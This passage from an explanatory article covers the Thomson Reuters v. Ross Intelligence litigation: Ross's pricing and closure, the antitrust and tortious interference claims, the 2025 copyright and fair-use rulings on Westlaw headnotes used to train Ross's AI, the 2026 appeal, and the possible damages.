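At $89, Ross cost slightly less than Westlaw's New York plan and covered the whole country. It cost a little under a quarter as much as Westlaw's $396 plan. Ross's price could therefore be truthfully advertised as "in line with" the New York plan, even though it was far below the price of the other. Calling it "a tiny fraction" of Westlaw's price exaggerates the difference for small firms, but not for the largest, which Ross said paid Westlaw millions of dollars a year.

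Low prices did not make Ross stand out among Westlaw's rivals, however. LexisNexis and Casetext both advertised lower starting prices in 2019, though those plans may have covered less. Ross used up about $13 million of investors' money in six years, or roughly $2.2 million a year. To replace that with subscriptions at $89 a month, it would have needed about 2,000 more paying lawyers, even if serving them had cost nothing.

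### Whether Ross would have survived without the suit

Artificial Lawyer doubted that Ross would have survived as an independent company even without the lawsuit. Ross's technology had been cutting-edge in 2016 and 2017, the site wrote, but LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had since built machine learning into their own much larger services. The site also found only 15 people at Ross on LinkedIn, which seemed very few after six years and several rounds of funding. That count is weak evidence because it was made on the day Ross announced its closure, after the company had been short of money for some time, and does not show how large Ross was before the suit.

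Even so, Artificial Lawyer thought that "on balance" the court case had finally forced Ross to close. Without it, the site expected Ross to have had to merge with another company within a few years. This can fit Ross's account, because the founders had said from the start that the suit was hurting their chances of a merger. Weak sales explain why Ross needed an investor or a buyer, and the suit is a plausible reason why it found neither. Mergers between small legal research companies were still possible, since Ross's suppliers Fastcase and Casemaker had merged by January 2021.

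## What the courts decided after Ross closed

Ross filed its first counterclaims in December 2020 to stop Thomson Reuters from dropping the case before a ruling.

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs voluntary dismissal, supports Arruda's worry. Under that rule, a motion to dismiss does not count as an answer, so seven months into the lawsuit Thomson Reuters could still have dropped it without Judge Stark's permission.

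Ross removed that option by answering the interference claim. The part of its motion to dismiss that it withdrew almost certainly concerned the same claim, because in January 2021 ROSS Intelligence described only the copyright issues as subject to its "pending motion to dismiss". (Stark ruled on both claims in March 2021 anyway.)

Ross's answer alone was probably enough to prevent Thomson Reuters from dismissing the case by notice, although Rule 41 does not say whether an answer to only part of a complaint counts. The counterclaims gave Ross further protection, because if Thomson Reuters had asked the judge to dismiss the case and Ross had objected, the judge could have agreed only if the counterclaims could continue on their own. In the January version of the counterclaims, Ross asked the court to forbid Thomson Reuters from alleging that Ross had interfered with any contract. Ross could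 have shown investors a ruling on that request even if Thomson Reuters had withdrawn.

### The antitrust counterclaims

In January 2021 Ross added claims under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits improper ways of keeping a monopoly and agreements that restrain trade. Ross alleged that Westlaw controlled over 80% of the market for legal search and protected its position with restrictive sales terms and "a web of sham copyrights and intimidation tactics". It also brought claims under state unfair competition law.

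One of Ross's theories was tying, which means refusing to sell one product unless the customer also takes another. Ross complained that Thomson Reuters sold Westlaw's collection only together with its search tools.

Ross's other theory was that Thomson Reuters used sham litigation against competitors. US antitrust law generally protects a company's right to sue, even if it hopes to damage a rival by suing. The exception is a sham suit, which the Supreme Court defined in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). The suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. The court considers motive only if the suit is baseless, and asks whether the plaintiff meant to harm a competitor through the litigation itself, for example through its cost, whatever the result. Some courts use a looser test when a company has filed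 a series of suits without regard to their merits.

Under the 1993 test, Ross had to show that the lawsuit was hopeless, even if the suit had closed the company and Thomson Reuters had intended it to.

Stark ruled on the counterclaims on April 26, 2022. He allowed the tying theory to proceed, as LawNext's *In Westlaw ROSS Litigation, Judge Allows ROSS's Antitrust Case to Move Forward* (2022) reported, but not the sham litigation theory. Hu (2022) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Can't Escape Counterclaims In Westlaw Suit* that Ross had failed to show a sham. Stark had found both of Thomson Reuters' claims plausible in 2021, which made a sham harder to show, though a claim that is plausible as pleaded can still be baseless. Thomson Reuters' later success on copyright makes a sham harder still to show, because the Supreme Court treats a winning suit as reasonable by definition.

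On September 27, 2024, Bibas, who had taken over the case, granted summary judgment to Thomson Reuters on the tying theory, ending Ross's counterclaims. Bloomberg Law's *Thomson Reuters Gets Antitrust Claims Axed in AI Copyright Suit* (2024) gives the date, and Law360's *AI Co.'s Antitrust Claims Against Thomson Reuters Tossed* quotes his two grounds. First, Ross had not shown that the search tool and the case-law collection were separate products. Courts decide this largely by asking whether enough customers want to buy the two separately, and Ross's employees could name only one such prospective customer. Second, Ross had not properly defined the market in which Thomson Reuters supposedly had too much power.

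### Tortious interference

Bibas ruled on Thomson Reuters' two claims on September 25, 2023. In its tortious interference claim, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had caused LegalEase to break three terms of its Westlaw contract. The terms prohibited using Westlaw's data to build a substitute, running software on Westlaw, and sharing passwords.

Ross replied that federal copyright law preempted, or displaced, the state-law claim. Preemption prevents a plaintiff from getting a second chance at a copyright claim by presenting it under state law. A state claim survives only if it differs in kind from a copyright claim.

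Bibas agreed with Ross about the first term. It restricted selling, distributing and displaying Westlaw's data, acts that copyright law already covers, and the only competitive threat it addressed was copying. This was a loss for Thomson Reuters because the term also covered the bulk transfer of court opinions.

The terms on bots and passwords survived because they control how people use and enter the site, and a subscriber can break either without copying anything. Breaking them also causes a different harm from copying. Thomson Reuters said that a bot and shared logins let LegalEase manage with fewer or shorter subscriptions, and Bibas accepted that Thomson Reuters had lost fees as a result. He also found it undisputed that LegalEase had a contract with West.

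He left the other three elements for trial: whether Ross knew the substance of the contract, whether it intentionally caused the breach, and whether it lacked justification. Thomson Reuters had considerable evidence on the first:

- Ross had tried to get a Westlaw contract itself.
- An investor had sent Ross a copy of Westlaw's terms.
- A Ross executive had posed as an individual lawyer to see the terms.
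- Ross executives had discussed particular provisions by email.

Ross replied that much of this happened well after its work with LegalEase. It said it had never seen LegalEase's contract, only a Canadian version of Westlaw's terms, and that West could tailor its agreements. Thomson Reuters said the versions were materially the same and rarely altered.

Ross could not have learned what LegalEase had promised when LegalEase was writing the memos by reading the terms from later years. Even if Ross knew that the contract prohibited bots, it may not have known that LegalEase was using one. Bibas found Ross's knowledge of the bot and the shared passwords "far less clear" than its knowledge that LegalEase was using Westlaw.

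Neither later copyright ruling resolved this claim. When Bibas revised his 2023 opinion in 2025, he listed only copyright and fair use as the matters he was deciding, and the appeal concerned two copyright questions. There is no report that Thomson Reuters has dropped the claim, so it appears to be still awaiting trial on the three disputed elements. In 2023, Bibas rejected Ross's general complaint about delay but did not discuss the two-year California time limit that Ross had also raised.

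### The copyright ruling of 2023

In 2023 Judge Bibas refused to decide most of the copyright claim without a jury. He found that some copying had occurred, since LegalEase admitted copying at least portions of headnotes and Ross did not dispute that LegalEase had access to them. But copying is infringement only if it takes protected expression, and Bibas thought a jury had to decide how far the headnotes differed from the opinions they summarised.

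The judge rejected one of Ross's main defences, that a few thousand headnotes were a tiny part of Westlaw, which was registered as a compilation. He held that a compilation copyright also covers the original pieces inside it, so each headnote counted separately.

He also explained in the opinion how Ross could be a direct infringer even though LegalEase wrote the memos. Ross put copies of the memos on its servers and its employees' computers, and made more copies while preparing the memos for training. If a memo question unlawfully copied a headnote, so did each copy Ross made of that question. Thomson Reuters would not need to prove that Ross knew where the question came from, because direct infringement does not require knowledge or intent.

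Bibas left the claims of contributory and vicarious infringement for trial. Ross's knowledge mattered to the contributory claim, and its control over LegalEase mattered to the vicarious claim. One witness said Ross dictated LegalEase's practices, while Ross had evidence that LegalEase was secretive and resisted micromanagement.

### How Bibas compared the texts

The trial was due in August 2024. While preparing for it, Bibas decided that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough". He postponed the trial, invited new motions, and on February 11, 2025 reversed much of that ruling.

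Bibas first changed his mind about originality. In 2023 he had treated a headnote's overlap with the opinion as decisive. He now compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing which parts of a block of marble to remove. On this view, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word can be original, because the editor chose the quotation.

Proving that Ross had copied a particular headnote was a separate problem. A memo question can resemble a headnote because the drafter copied the headnote or because both restate the same opinion, so proof requires comparing all three texts. In the invented example of the forgotten ring, the drafter most likely took "mere forgetfulness" from the headnote, because the phrase is not in the opinion.

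Ross's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, had done much of this work. She paired each of the roughly 25,000 questions with the most similar headnote, and each headnote with the most similar passage in the opinion. She scored each pair's similarity from one to five. A total of 2,830 questions closely matched a headnote that was still under copyright and was not a near-copy of the opinion.

In 2023 Bibas excluded 1,623 of these headnotes because Thomson Reuters had not listed them in time, and sent another 1,019 to the jury because Ross disputed them. Ross made no specific objection to the remaining 188. In 2025 he considered all of them, comparing the texts himself one by one. He found infringement for 2,243, or 79%, because he thought the copying was too obvious for a reasonable jury to deny.

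Outsiders cannot check the result because the questions and headnotes are sealed. Bibas published an invented example based on a Supreme Court definition of originality. It illustrates the method but is not a very good example of obvious copying, because the question, the headnote and the opinion all contain the phrase "some minimal degree of creativity". A drafter could have written the question from the opinion alone.

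LegalEase gave its drafters a guide to making questions from headnotes without simply copying and pasting, which is further evidence that the headnotes were the source. Ross's lawyer told the court that Ross had used 80% of the memos for initial training and 20% for checking the results. He also said Ross had discarded some, but Bibas took the percentages to mean that Ross had used practically all of them.

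Bibas rejected Ross's remaining defences, including innocent infringement. That defence can only reduce damages, and it is unavailable when the copied work carries a copyright notice, as Westlaw's headnotes do. He therefore did not have to decide whether Ross had acted innocently. He also left much of the copyright claim undecided:

| Material | Position after the 2025 ruling |
|---|---|
| 2,243 headnotes | Ross infringed them, except any whose copyright has expired |
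| The rest of the 2,830 | For trial |
| A second batch of 5,367 headnotes | For trial |
| Other headnotes among the 21,787 at issue | For trial |
| Key Number System | Original, but whether and how Ross used it is for trial |
| 500 annotated opinions | For trial |

### Fair use and the appeal

Ross could not normally have appealed until the whole case was over, but at both sides' request, Bibas certified two questions for an early appeal: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System were original, and whether Ross's use of the headnotes was fair. Law360's *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025) reports that he still thought his ruling was right and that the Third Circuit accepted the appeal on June 17, 2025. The court heard the case in June 2026 and affirmed the ruling on September 29.

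Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken, and the effect on the original's market. In 2023 Bibas thought Ross might win if its software studied the headnotes only for language patterns. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that in 2025 he decided the first and fourth factors for Thomson Reuters and the less important second and third for Ross. Ross had meant to replace Westlaw, but it never showed the headnotes to customers. The appeals court also rejected fair use, and Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". Dave Hansen's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) criticised the court's treatment of merger, the rule that nobody can own an expression if there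 are very few ways to express the idea. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. But Ross's system was not generative, so a court could treat a chatbot differently.

Ross contested less on appeal than it had in 2020. For the purposes of the appeal, it did not challenge the finding that LegalEase and its subcontractor had copied Westlaw headnotes, or dispute that their actions were attributable to Ross. Although the originality of the Key Number System was one of the certified questions, Ross never argued that the system was unoriginal, so the appeals court treated the point as forfeited.

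These concessions, and two courts' holdings that the headnotes are protected, make it very hard to defend Arruda's 2020 claim that Ross never used Westlaw's proprietary data. His claim that Ross never asked for the data is still open. Ross accepted responsibility for LegalEase's actions only for the appeal. It did not concede that it had ordered the copying or known about it, and no court has decided what it knew.

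### Rehearing, trial and damages

Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. On October 7, 2026, it asked for until November 3 to file its petition, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026), and Thomson Reuters did not object. Ross argued in the petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question," as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

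As of early December 2026, there are no reports of a decision on the rehearing petition or of a petition to the Supreme Court. Ross does not need to petition the Supreme Court yet, because the 90-day limit normally restarts when an appeals court refuses a rehearing. A pending rehearing petition also delays the case's formal return to the trial court. There is no reported trial date.

No court has awarded damages, and the possible amount depends heavily on how the infringed works are counted. A copyright owner can choose statutory damages, which are normally $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each of the 2,243 headnotes counted as a work, the total could be from about $1.7 million to $336 million. But the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when setting these damages, which could reduce the number of awards to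 a handful. Bibas left open whether Thomson Reuters would base its case at trial on individual headnotes or on Westlaw as a compilation.
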